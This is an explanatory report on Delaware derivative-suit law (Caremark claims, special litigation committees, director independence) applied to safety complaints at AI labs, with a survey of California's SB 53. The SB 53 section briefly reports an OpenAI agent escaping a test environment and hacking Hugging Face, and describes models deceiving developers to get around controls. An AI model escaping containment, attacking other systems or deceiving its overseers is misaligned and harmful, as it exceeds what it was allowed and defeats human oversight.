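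The defenders seem right that a thick file of reports should not count as evidence of disloyalty, but it is also weak evidence that the board dealt with the problem. A court deciding a Caremark claim can leave open whether the board did so, because the court is looking for bad faith. Someone reviewing a safety complaint at a lab has to settle that question, since an honest, attentive board may still have released a model that it should have held back. A lab that borrowed Delaware's procedure would therefore need to test instead whether the release met the framework and whether the risk was acceptable.

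### Which AI safety duties are law

A stockholder has a weak Caremark claim if a release was dangerous but lawful, so the chances of success depend heavily on which safety duties a legislature has enacted.

California has gone furthest in this area with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with its heaviest duties falling on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these large developers to do the following:

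- **Framework.** They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must review it every year and, according to National Law Review, update it within 30 days of a material change.
- **Release reports.** Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, as Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes.
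- **Incident reports.** They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The statutory text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, cuts this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Internal use.** They must also regularly send that office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, as O’Melveny explains.
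- **Internal channel.** They must let certain employees report dangers anonymously, and may not retaliate against them.

The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, including a failure to meet the framework requirements, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). That is a small sum for a large lab. For directors, the fine matters less than possible liability under Caremark, because SB 53 can turn a company's own promise into a legal duty, and directors can be liable under Caremark for knowingly breaking a legal duty.

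SB 53's coverage is narrow, however. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage through means such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Most events that count as critical safety incidents involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law, but the month after the attack it asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California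 to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

SB 53 also does not forbid a lab to release a dangerous model. Whether a particular release breaks the law often depends on what the lab wrote in its framework. Suppose the invented lab's model helps criminals with a cyberattack, and the lab pays $400 million to settle the victims' claims. A stockholder sues the directors, and the board's papers show one of three things:

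1. The framework says that the lab will "take test results into account". The directors read the worrying results, discussed them for an hour and approved the release. The claim almost certainly fails, because the directors took a business risk.
2. The framework says that the lab will not release a model above a certain score until an outside firm has tested its safeguards. The directors knew that the model was above the score and that nobody had tested the safeguards, and they approved the release anyway. This is a strong claim, since they knowingly broke a commitment that SB 53 required the lab to keep.
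3. The framework has the same strict rule. The directors believed that the outside tests were complete, but had received monthly reports of gaps in them, each with a plan for closing the gaps. This looks like Boeing, and the claim probably fails.

A lab that wants to limit its directors' legal exposure therefore has a reason to write its framework vaguely or to loosen a strict rule before a launch. SB 53 requires labs to publish and justify such a change, so outsiders could at least see it.

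The internal reporting channel could matter more to a Caremark claim than the fines do. SB 53 requires the lab to send monthly updates to any employee who uses the channel, and to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If the employee accuses a particular officer or director, the lab need not share the report with that person. An engineer can therefore get a specific warning to the board, and after Regions Bank, directors would be unwise to assume that a complaint alone can't be a red flag. But the channel serves only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted.

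New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Under the terms announced then, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a release today could not breach it. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The announced terms did not include an internal channel like California's. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

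Outside groups already allege violations of SB 53. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*). If directors knew an assessment was missing and left it that way, a stockholder could plead a knowing violation of law, but would still have difficulty showing what the violation cost the company.

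### The suits so far

The AI-related derivative suits of 2026 mostly concern copyright, privacy and disclosure. An Adobe stockholder sued the company's chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers in April, alleging that they knowingly let Adobe train small language models on pirated books. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, lists the suit's claims as breach of fiduciary duty, waste and misleading disclosures, and predicts that the defendants will rely on the demand requirement and the business judgment rule.

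In November an Alphabet stockholder sued 13 directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) describes allegations that the company trained models on pirated datasets and took people's voiceprints without the consent that Illinois law requires. Both complaints accuse the defendants of following an "ask forgiveness not approval" model. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports a similar copyright suit against Apple's directors and executives. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports a suit against Nvidia's directors and officers over what the company disclosed about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under US investigation.

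The copyright complaints allege an unlawful business strategy, much as the Massey stockholders did, and not merely excessive risk-taking, because Delaware law treats the two differently. Their allegations remain unproven. *Operational AI Washing*, written by Akerman lawyers for Law360, noted that no final Delaware decision had yet applied Caremark to a failure of AI governance.

A privacy case against Meta got further than any of these, reaching trial on 16 July 2025. Meta's stockholders sought $8 billion from directors and officers, including Mark Zuckerberg, over fines and other costs that followed Facebook's handling of users' data. The stockholders could point to a specific legal duty because they argued that the defendants had let the company violate a 2012 Federal Trade Commission order. A commentary listed on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page calls it perhaps the first trial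 of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified, so the court never decided whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

No stockholder appears to have brought a derivative suit over an AI agent's hacking or a lab's decision to deploy a dangerous model. One likely reason is that these incidents have not yet cost a lab a large sum that a stockholder could ask the directors to repay. Another is that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

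California took a different route in November 2026, when its attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, alleging that the company "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. If the state wins a large sum, OpenAI's stockholders would have a loss to sue over, as Fox's did after the Dominion settlement, but they would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

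## How does a special litigation committee investigate and end a lawsuit?

A stockholder who gets past the demand requirement controls the company's claim, but the board can take it back by appointing an SLC. The law firm Simpson Thacher quotes a judge who said in 1984 that the procedure "takes the case away from the plaintiff" and hands the allegations to agents of the company.

### The Zapata suit

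Delaware's rules for these committees come from *Zapata v. Maldonado*, which began as a dispute over tax. In 1970 Zapata's board approved a plan that gave certain officers and directors options to buy its stock, according to Rubin's comment *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). In June 1975 a stockholder, William Maldonado, sued ten officers and directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they had moved up the date for exercising the options to reduce their own taxes. An executive who exercises such an option pays income tax on the difference between the option price and the market price, and the company can deduct a similar amount. Exercising before an expected rise in the share price therefore reduced both the executives' tax and Zapata's deduction.

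Maldonado made no demand on the board, because every director was a defendant. By June 1979 four of the defendants had left the board. The remaining directors appointed two new outside directors and made them an "Independent Investigation Committee". The board declared that the committee's decision would be final and binding on the company, with no review by the board.

In September the committee decided that Zapata should seek dismissal of Maldonado's two suits and a similar one in Texas. *Directors' Business Judgment in Terminating Derivative Suits Subject to Judicial Review* (1981), a law review note, lists the committee's twelve reasons. Some concerned the merits. For example, the claims looked weak and the company did not seem to have suffered much harm. Other reasons, such as cost, bad publicity, distraction and the effect on employees' morale, would apply to almost any suit against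 senior managers. An AI lab could cite bad publicity and low morale against nearly any safety complaint.

Special litigation committees were only a few years old. Courts had long let boards drop suits against outsiders, but not suits in which most of the directors were defendants. In 1976 a federal court in New York accepted that Exxon's board could avoid this limit by delegating the decision to directors who were not involved.

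Courts then disagreed about whether Zapata's committee could end the lawsuits. In January 1980 a federal judge in New York ended the suit there, holding that the business judgment rule protected the committee's decision. In March the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to end Maldonado's other suit, reasoning that a stockholder had a right to continue such a case even if the company objected. A federal court in Texas also refused to end the suit before it. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed with Zapata that the company was in "a procedural gridlock".

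The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both answers, since it wanted neither the stockholder nor the company to have the last word. Automatic deference to the committee would ignore who its members were judging: fellow directors, who in this case had also appointed them. The judges wondered whether a feeling of "there but for the grace of God go I" might influence the members, perhaps without their realising it. They did not think that checking the committee's independence, good faith and investigation would always catch this, so they set a test with two steps:

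1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and that it had reasonable bases for its conclusions. The court presumes none of this.
2. If the company succeeds, the judge may go on to decide, using the court's own business judgment, whether the suit should end.

### From resolution to report

A board creates an SLC by resolution. The accused directors may vote for it, as they did at Zapata, but they must then give up their say over the outcome, because a veto would let them decide the claim against themselves.

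A lawsuit over a stock sale by Carvana, an online seller of used cars, shows how the rest of the procedure works. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, Carvana's share price fell from about $83 to $29 in three weeks. The company raised $600 million by selling stock to selected investors at $45 a share. Its controlling stockholders, Ernest Garcia II and his son Ernest Garcia III, the chief executive, together bought $50 million of that stock. By the end of the year the shares were at almost $240, and Garcia II had sold more than $1.2 billion of Carvana stock. Stockholders sued the Garcias, alleging that they had pushed the company into an unnecessary sale at an artificially low price.

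The court excused demand in June 2022 because three of the six directors were allegedly conflicted. In August the board created an SLC of two directors, Michael Maroone and Neha Parikh. Neither had known the Garcias before joining the board, but both were on it when it approved the sale. The suit named only the Garcias as defendants. The rule suggested earlier for AI labs would have barred both directors from the committee, because it would disqualify anyone who approved the disputed decision.

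Carvana's management recommended two law firms, and the committee chose Wilson Sonsini as its counsel. It also hired Houlihan Lokey, an investment bank, to study the price and the alternatives to the sale. Letting the chief executive's subordinates suggest the investigators seems an avoidable mistake, even if the firm they suggest is good.

Next, the committee asked the court for a stay, or pause, of the lawsuit while it investigated. The court granted six months and later added about a month. A stay does not stop the conduct that the suit is about. This mattered little at Carvana because the sale had closed two years earlier, but at an AI lab, a disputed model could keep running throughout the investigation.

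*In re Carvana Co. Stockholders Litigation*, an opinion by the head of the Court of Chancery (McCormick, 2024), describes the committee's seven-month investigation. The committee's lawyers met the stockholders' lawyers to hear their theory of the case and negotiated with them over which records to collect, including emails, text messages and Slack messages. They reviewed more than 100,000 pages, including 18,000 documents from the files of 18 people. They also interviewed 16 witnesses, including both Garcias, every director, the managers involved in the sale, company lawyers and outside investors.

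The negotiation over records is worth copying because a complainant usually knows where to look, and an investigator who has agreed on the search in advance will find it harder to leave out awkward messages. The committee could also get material that stockholders would now struggle to obtain by inspecting company records before suing.

The committee's 170-page report, with 115 exhibits, concluded that the claims lacked merit and that pursuing them would cost Carvana more than it could expect to recover. An outside investor, T. Rowe Price, had bargained the price down from the $50 Carvana wanted, and one of its funds had found even $45 too expensive and refused to buy. The Garcias already owned so much of Carvana that selling new stock cheaply would, on balance, have hurt them. The committee conceded that the board could have done more to manage Garcia III's conflict, for example by having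 independent directors negotiate, but judged that there had been no time.

McCormick found that the committee had met its burden, and she ended the suit in March 2024, about 19 months after the board formed the committee.

### What the judge examines

The stockholder has the burden of showing that demand would be futile. Once a committee asks to end the suit, the burden shifts to the committee, and the court treats the request much like a motion for summary judgment. Courts grant summary judgment only when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters.

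The stockholder therefore does not have to prove that a committee member was biased. Evidence that leaves a real doubt is enough, because the committee must prove its independence. Such doubts defeated a committee at Oracle in 2003 and another at Coinbase in January 2026. The doubt at Coinbase came from one member's connections to a defendant, as A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Special Litigation Committee's Motion To Terminate* explains. The committee must also prove its good faith and the quality of its investigation. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether the committee ignored an important witness, the motion should fail.

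The committee has to prove only that it had reasonable bases for concluding that the company should drop the claim, even if doubt remains about whether the defendants did anything wrong. It may want to end even a claim that it thinks would probably succeed, because the lawsuit would cost the company more than it could recover.

The stockholder can test all this through some discovery, meaning a right to obtain documents and question witnesses. In *Zapata*, the court allowed "limited" discovery into the committee and its work. At Carvana, the stockholders' evidence included depositions (questioning under oath) of both committee members and a representative of Houlihan Lokey. They could have demanded much more in preparing for a trial.

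The second step lets the judge allow a suit to continue even though the committee did everything properly. The judges in *Zapata* meant it for cases where a committee satisfies the letter of the first step but not its spirit, or where a dismissal would cut off a grievance that deserves more attention. They told the Court of Chancery to weigh how strong the company's interest in dismissal is and, where appropriate, to also consider law and public policy.

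Critics thought this went too far. The 1981 law review note called it "an extremely large expansion of the judiciary's role", since judges had rarely substituted their own business judgment for a board's. It suggested that making the board prove it had acted reasonably might be enough. The law professor John Coffee notes that the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics that drafts model rules, also left the second step out of its principles for derivative suits.

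The critics have a good point about ordinary business claims, because a judge knows less than two well-advised directors about whether a lawsuit is worth its cost. Their argument is weaker for a safety complaint, because a committee that considers only the company's interest could reasonably decide to ignore a danger mostly to people outside the company, and nothing in the first step would stop it. Public policy is the most natural place in Delaware's procedure for a court to consider those people's interests.

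### States that defer to the committee

New York's highest court had taken a different approach in *Auerbach v. Bennett* (1979). The telephone company GTE had discovered that it might have paid more than $11 million in bribes and kickbacks, and that some of its directors had been involved. A stockholder sued. The board formed a committee of three directors who had joined after the payments, and the committee decided that the suit should end.

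A lower New York court had wanted to examine whether that decision was reasonable, but the high court reversed it. Judges could ask whether the members were independent and their procedures adequate, but could not second-guess the conclusion. In the court's words, the business judgment rule "shields the deliberations and conclusions" of the board's chosen representatives. A committee that interviewed nobody would fail this test, but a strange result would not matter if the committee had interviewed everybody. Nevada's Supreme Court chose *Auerbach* over *Zapata* in 2017.

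In Model Act states, the burden of proof depends on whether most of the board was independent. If the stockholder bears it, the court in effect presumes that the directors who rejected the claim behaved properly, and the stockholder must show that they were not independent or did not act in good faith after a reasonable inquiry.

In the earlier example, the chief executive of an invented lab lied to a regulator about a failed safety test, at a cost of $300 million. Suppose five of the lab's nine directors are conflicted, and the board names two of its unconnected outside directors as a committee. They investigate carefully and confirm that the chief executive knew the letter was false. But they conclude that the chief executive could repay only a small part of the money and that a trial would frighten customers, so they ask the court to end the suit.

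Under *Auerbach*, the judge would check the two directors' ties and how they had investigated, and would then almost certainly grant the request. In a Model Act state, the company would carry the burden of proof because most of its board was conflicted, but it could probably meet that burden. A Delaware judge would also ask whether the evidence supported what the directors had said about money and customers. Even if it did, the judge could refuse the request, reasoning that an executive should not escape a claim over a lie about safety because the truth would be bad for business. It is uncertain whether a judge would do so, but the committee would have to prepare for that.

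### How many faults a court will forgive

Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, used a committee with a single member. General Electric (GE) held 62.5% of the votes in Baker Hughes, and in 2018 five of the company's nine directors were GE nominees. GE was deep in debt and wanted to sell some of its Baker Hughes shares before a contract allowed it to. Three independent directors waived the restriction in November 2018 as part of a larger deal. Baker Hughes bought back some of the shares, and GE would charge 10% to 25% above cost for certain turbines it had supplied at cost. Stockholders sued for more than $1 billion, claiming the deal was unfair to Baker Hughes, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Court Approves Findings by Baker Hughes Special Litigation Committee* (2023). The law firm represented the committee.

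After the court excused demand, the board gave the claims to a committee of one director, who had joined after the defendants filed their motions to dismiss. The committee investigated for nine months and wrote a report of at least 298 pages. It concluded that the deal would probably satisfy entire fairness, Delaware's strictest standard of review, under which a court examines both the process and the price. The three independent directors had their own bankers and lawyers, met formally 14 times during the negotiations, and refused to lift the restriction until GE offered acceptable terms.

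The stockholders took discovery and attacked the committee from every side. They objected to its member's acquaintance with directors who were not defendants, to gifts of wine for virtual happy hours, and to its methods of collecting documents and interviewing witnesses. Will (2023), in *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation*, called the arguments "strong in number but weak in substance" and ended the suit. But the opinion admits three faults:

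- **One member.** Will considered a committee of one "not ideal", since a sole member has no colleague to disagree.
- **Private messages.** The member had exchanged a handful of messages with someone under investigation.
- **A gap in the report.** The committee had looked into whether advisers on the deal had conflicts of interest, but the report left this out.

Will decided that these faults raised no doubt about the committee's independence, its thoroughness or the reasonableness of its conclusions. That is sensible for a few messages, but the gap in the report is harder to excuse, because no one could have known from the report alone that the committee had examined the advisers at all. Will also wrote that the court "will generally support" a committee that follows the rules, which suggests that the second step seldom changes the result.

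Will had also heard the committee's member testify in person. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in February 2024. Law360's *Strategies For Single Member Special Litigation Committees* (2024) highlights the court's approval of the live testimony, because committee members usually give evidence only in depositions. In the 2026 ART.com litigation, a committee's investigation was the subject of a trial. Questioning a member in front of the judge is a good way to find out whether the member understood the investigation or left it to the lawyers.

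Even though the committee won, the case took more than four years from the board's resolution to the end of the appeal. The investigation took only nine months of that. A lab that wanted an answer while a model was still in use could wait for an investigation, perhaps a shorter one, but not for three years of argument about it.

### When the committee hands the case back

Sometimes a committee decides that a claim should go ahead and lets the stockholder pursue it. Oracle's committee did this in 2019, after stockholders claimed that Oracle had paid too much for NetSuite, a software company it bought in 2016 for $9.3 billion. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, had owned a large stake in NetSuite.

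The stockholders wanted to use what the committee had learned. The Court of Chancery gave them access to documents the committee had relied on. But in July 2020, according to Morris James' *Delaware Business Litigation Report*, it refused to make the committee hand over its work product. Work product is material lawyers prepare with litigation in mind, and here it included memos of the committee's interviews. The stockholders went to trial without the memos, lost, and challenged the refusal on appeal. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the refusal in January 2025.

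The stockholders could still question the same witnesses, but they could not compare the answers with what the witnesses had told the committee, perhaps more freely, several years before. However, witnesses may say less to a committee, and its lawyers may write less down, if they expect an opponent to read the notes. An engineer who describes a safety failure to a lab's investigators might well hold back for the same reason. A lab could promise to protect interview notes and still give the complainant the test results, the approvals and the messages sent at the time.

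### A report written for an opponent

The Baker Hughes and Carvana committees had to write for a reader who wanted to prove them wrong. A committee that expects such a reader has good reason to interview difficult witnesses and to avoid explaining away evidence without support.

The check has limits. McCormick's account of what happened at Carvana comes almost entirely from the committee's own report. An opponent with limited discovery can show that a committee skipped a question or that a member had a friend among the accused, but will find it much harder to show that 18,000 documents that someone else chose and summarised would have supported a different account.

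## Can directors judge their colleagues impartially?

A special litigation committee can do careful work and still lose its motion to dismiss because one member is too close to a defendant. Courts presume that directors are independent when a stockholder pleads that demand would be futile, but they don't presume that committee members are independent when the committee asks to end the suit. A director whose relationships haven't changed could therefore count as independent at the first stage but not at the second.

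There are good reasons for the change. By that stage, a judge has usually found reason to doubt that the board, which chose the committee, can judge the claim fairly. The committee's members are also making a large request, to end a claim that might otherwise go to trial. And they know their own histories, which a stockholder can only piece together from outside.

### Two professors at Stanford

In January 2001 four directors of the software company Oracle sold some of their shares at $30 or more a share. One of them, the chief executive Larry Ellison, received $894 million for about 2% of his holding. On 1 March Oracle announced that it would miss its earnings forecast, and the shares fell 21% in a day, to under $17. Stockholders sued, alleging that the four had traded on inside information.

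Oracle's board gave the claims to two Stanford professors, the computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina and the law professor Joseph Grundfest, who had served on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Both had joined the board after the sales. Their lawyers interviewed 70 witnesses, and their report, 1,110 pages without its appendices, concluded that Oracle should drop the claims.

The report mentioned that one defendant, Michael Boskin, also taught at Stanford. It added that another, Donald Lucas, had given the university money, including $50,000 in stock for the law school after Grundfest gave a speech at his request. The stockholders found much more in discovery. Strine (2003), in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*, described the court's "shock" at these further ties:

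- **Boskin** had taught Grundfest in the 1970s. Both now sat on the steering committee of the same economic policy institute at Stanford.
- **Lucas** chaired that institute's advisory board, and its conference centre bore his name. He had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money, and a family foundation that he chaired had given $11.7 million.
- **Ellison** had discussed paying for a $170 million scholarship programme at Stanford, and had told a newspaper that he would leave the university his $100 million house. He later said that he would do neither.

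None of the defendants could hurt the professors financially. Both professors had tenure, neither raised money for the university, and Strine accepted that no defendant controlled them. The committee argued that this was enough to make them independent, and that facts they learned only in discovery could not have influenced them. The stockholders replied that if the committee could not find out whom the conference centre was named after, the court had little reason to trust the rest of its investigation.

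Strine thought the committee's test was too narrow because it considered only control. He gave the example of two independently wealthy brothers on the same board. Under the committee's test, one could investigate the other, which no sensible person would accept. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," Strine wrote. Directors belong to institutions in which certain things are "just not done", and the law should not assume that they are people "of unusual social bravery". Oracle had asked two professors to consider accusing a colleague and two of their university's benefactors of conduct that is also a crime. Strine found that this might have biased the professors, though not that it had, and refused to end the suit.

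Even the judge, Strine, had a small tie to Grundfest. He disclosed in a footnote that he had spoken the year before at a programme for company directors that Grundfest ran at Stanford.

The remaining defendants later won without a trial, and the court's reasoning largely followed the committee's report, so the professors may well have been right. But the stockholders could not tell that from a report by people with undisclosed ties to the accused. The committee could have avoided much of the trouble by disclosing those ties in the report.

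### Fifty investments together

The Coinbase committee also failed because of one member's ties, although these ties were more commercial than the professors'. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went public in April 2021 through a direct listing, which let existing stockholders sell their shares immediately. Several directors and officers sold about $2.9 billion of stock. A month later, Coinbase announced disappointing earnings and a plan to raise money, and the share price fell sharply. The directors and officers who sold before the announcement had avoided losses of about $1.09 billion. A stockholder sued in April 2023, alleging that they had used inside information.

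One defendant was Marc Andreessen, a Coinbase director and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had sold $118.7 million of Coinbase stock. In February 2024, eight days after the court let the suit go ahead, the board gave it to a committee of two directors, Kelly Kramer and Gokul Rajaram. Neither had sold shares in the listing. They investigated for ten months, collected roughly 60,000 documents, interviewed 21 witnesses and concluded in a 332-page report that the claims had no merit.

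Nobody challenged Kramer's independence. The dispute was about Rajaram, and McCormick (2026), in *Adam Grabski ex rel. Coinbase Global, Inc., v. Marc Andreessen, et al*, set out the evidence on both sides:

| Rajaram's ties | What Rajaram or the committee replied |
|---|---|
| Andreessen backed Rajaram's start-up in 2007 and sat on its three-person advisory board. Facebook, where Andreessen was a director, bought it in 2010, and the proceeds made up nearly half of Rajaram's net worth. | Rajaram had no material tie to Andreessen and would sue him without hesitation. |
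| Rajaram or his fund, Firebolt, had joined at least 50 funding rounds alongside Andreessen Horowitz since 2019. The stakes might be worth $2 million to $4 million. | Rajaram was worth about $400 million, and the investments had not yet made a profit. |
| Andreessen had put $850,000 into Firebolt, whose website named him among the investors who helped it find deals. | The website was marketing, and Andreessen had done nothing to help. |
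| Rajaram exchanged hundreds of emails with Andreessen Horowitz during the investigation, including dozens of referrals. | Many were standard introductions that Rajaram sent to numerous venture capital firms. |

The committee also argued that Andreessen was under investigation, not Andreessen Horowitz, so the court should ignore what Rajaram earned alongside the firm. McCormick disagreed, because the firm had made the disputed trades and kept the money. She also found it hard to call $2 million to $4 million immaterial, even for someone as rich as Rajaram. Rajaram swore that he believed he was independent, but that did not decide the matter. The court had to ask whether the relationships created "an unacceptable risk of bias", and it found that together they did. Doubt about Rajaram was enough to defeat the committee because it had only two members.

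Cabin, Feldman and Herrold (2026), in *Chancery Denies SLC's Motion to Terminate Coinbase Derivative Suit*, advise companies that a challenger needs no "smoking gun", since several modest ties can together cast doubt on a committee member's independence. They also warn that two-member committees are especially vulnerable to such challenges.

The emails seem the hardest of these facts to excuse. While Rajaram was helping to decide whether Coinbase should sue Andreessen, he asked someone at Andreessen's firm to keep him in mind for future investments. He could have stopped doing business with the firm for ten months, even though he could not change his career history.

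The burden of proof probably mattered as much as the ties themselves. In the Fidelity National Financial case, the court counted directors as independent despite their long business ties to the chairman, but they had the benefit of a presumption of independence that Rajaram lacked.

McCormick thought the Coinbase report might still prove correct, as Oracle's had. She wrote that it "paints a compelling narrative" for the defendants and might win them a judgment without a trial. But nearly three years after the stockholder sued, the case was still unresolved, largely because the board had picked the wrong person for the committee in its first fortnight.

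### The committee's lawyers

A committee's lawyers usually run much of its investigation, so the committee generally has to show that they are independent too. Coinbase's committee interviewed seven law firms and chose Wilson Sonsini, which had advised Carvana's committee. The firm had represented Andreessen personally in the 2000s. During the investigation, it represented Andreessen Horowitz in at least ten funding rounds, which raised more than $700 million.

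Wilson Sonsini told the committee at the outset about its ongoing work for businesses linked to the defendants. It expected about $800,000 in fees from that work and did not consider the amount material. Different lawyers represented the committee and those businesses. A former Court of Chancery judge led the team advising the committee, and the stockholder did not dispute the judge's independence.

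McCormick did not need to decide whether the firm was independent, because the doubt about Rajaram was enough. She called the overlap only "suboptimal", which is mild given that the firm was helping Andreessen Horowitz's companies raise money while investigating Andreessen Horowitz's trades. Separate teams stop lawyers from sharing documents, but the firm could still lose a client. An AI lab would face the same problem with technical experts, because a company that tests models may depend on the lab for its next contract.

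### The limit on social awkwardness

In the Oracle opinion, Strine had also doubted that anyone in Palo Alto could accuse Ellison of insider trading without "some fear of social awkwardness". Because Andreessen has a similar standing in Silicon Valley, McCormick clarified that the remark was a fair social observation but not a statement of law. Neither fear of awkwardness nor living in a place where the defendant is important disqualifies a committee member. McCormick's concern about Rajaram was his own long history with Andreessen.

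If awkwardness alone disqualified reviewers, labs could seldom appoint people who were both independent and competent. Many of those who understand frontier models well enough to investigate a release have worked together or expect to see each other at conferences.

### Twenty dinners

The Delaware Supreme Court accepted closer social ties in a case about El Pollo Loco, a chain of chicken restaurants. The company raised prices in 2014 and 2015, and one manager suspected the increases were driving customers away. On an earnings call in May 2015, executives blamed other things. Five days later, three executives and the controlling stockholder, an investment vehicle run by Trimaran Capital, sold about $130 million of stock at $21.85 a share. By mid-August the share price was below $15.

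In *Diep v. Trimaran Pollo Partners, L.L.C* (Seitz, 2022), a stockholder alleged insider trading, and the board set up a committee of three. The committee reviewed over 249,000 documents and recommended dropping the suit. Two of its members, Carol Lynton and William Floyd, knew Dean Kehler, a director of the company who had helped authorise the stock sale for Trimaran.

Lynton had attended college with Kehler's wife, and all three had worked at Lehman Brothers in the 1980s. Since then Lynton had dined with the Kehlers about twenty times. She and Kehler had made small donations to each other's charities, and she had once asked him for business advice. Floyd served with Kehler on a nursing school's board of overseers, which had thirty members and met three or four times a year. Kehler had recruited both of them to El Pollo Loco's board. When Kehler approached Floyd, he said that the stock sale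 was neither illegal nor unethical, although it did not look good.

Chief Justice Seitz wrote for the majority that Lynton's relationship with the Kehlers was closer than one would ordinarily expect. But unlike the Oracle professors, Lynton and Floyd had disclosed their ties at the start. They had joined the board after the sale and faced no liability for it. They had hired lawyers with no earlier connection to the company, and nobody disputed the independence of the third member, Douglas Babb, who agreed with them. The majority thought Lynton and Floyd were unlikely to sacrifice their reputations for Kehler.

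The differences from Coinbase are fairly clear. Lynton's ties were social and mostly old, while Rajaram was still doing business with Andreessen's firm when he wrote his report. Some of the majority's reasons are weaker than others, though. Babb had once worked under Floyd at another company, and Floyd had recommended him for the board, so he was perhaps not the best person to act as a check on Floyd. Reputation may not be much of a safeguard either, because a director who clears a colleague after a long, orderly investigation seldom looks bad for it.

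Lynton and Floyd were on the board in 2016 when the company asked the court to dismiss the same suit. Proskauer's *Divided Delaware Supreme Court Decision Highlights Issues About Director Independence* identifies the central issue as whether directors who knew of that motion, and did not object, can later investigate the claim with an open mind. The judges split on this question. The dissent concluded that the board had at least tacitly approved the motion, and wanted committee members to be "above reproach". The majority found no evidence that either member had approved it or taken any real part in the decision. It also pointed out that "above reproach" came from a case about a one-person committee. The court had previously left open whether committee members must meet a higher standard of independence than other directors, or only carry the burden of proof.

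Other committees had prejudged claims more obviously. Before investigating, the chair of a committee at HealthSouth, a healthcare company, announced in a press release that the chief executive had not acted with wrongful intent. In *London v. Tyrrell* (2010), the committee's members had earlier reviewed the disputed valuations on an audit committee, and they described that review as an "attack" on the valuations. The court was not convinced that the members were independent.

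### Choosing reviewers for a lab

Suppose the invented lab's board wants someone to investigate the complaint that its chief executive released a model which had crossed a danger threshold. It considers four people:

1. A professor has written several papers with the chief executive, whose foundation pays for half of the professor's research group.
2. An investor has joined the chief executive in a dozen funding rounds and hopes to join more.
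3. A retired aviation regulator has met the chief executive at conferences and had dinner with them twice.
4. A well-known engineer has never met the chief executive, but wrote last month that the lab's danger thresholds were absurdly strict.

The professor resembles the members of the Oracle committee but is also financially dependent, and the investor resembles Rajaram. Delaware courts would very likely accept the regulator. The engineer has no personal tie but has already taken a position on something the committee must decide. The same would be true of someone who had written that no lab should release such models.

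Delaware law is less helpful with the engineer, because its cases on prejudgment concern a particular claim, not a general outlook. McCormick dismissed as conjecture an argument that Wilson Sonsini's close association with Silicon Valley gave it an ideological conflict. That seems right in a dispute over stock sales. But in AI safety, people's general views about the danger may largely determine how they read an ambiguous test result. A lab could not sensibly exclude everyone with an opinion, but it could exclude people who have publicly judged the particular model or threshold, and choose members whose general views differ.

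### A ruling in advance

According to Baker Botts' *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences*, Texas law lets a company ask a court early on to decide whether the directors on the committee that will assess a claim are independent. The court must hold a hearing within 45 days of the request and rule within 75. If it finds the directors independent, that ruling binds later proceedings unless someone discovers new facts that prove they are not.

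Coinbase moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in late 2025, so it could use this procedure for future claims. In its earlier case, an early ruling against Rajaram would have set the company back a few weeks while it replaced him, rather than the ten months it spent on the investigation and the further year of argument. If the court had instead ruled in his favour at that stage, the final report would have been much harder to attack.

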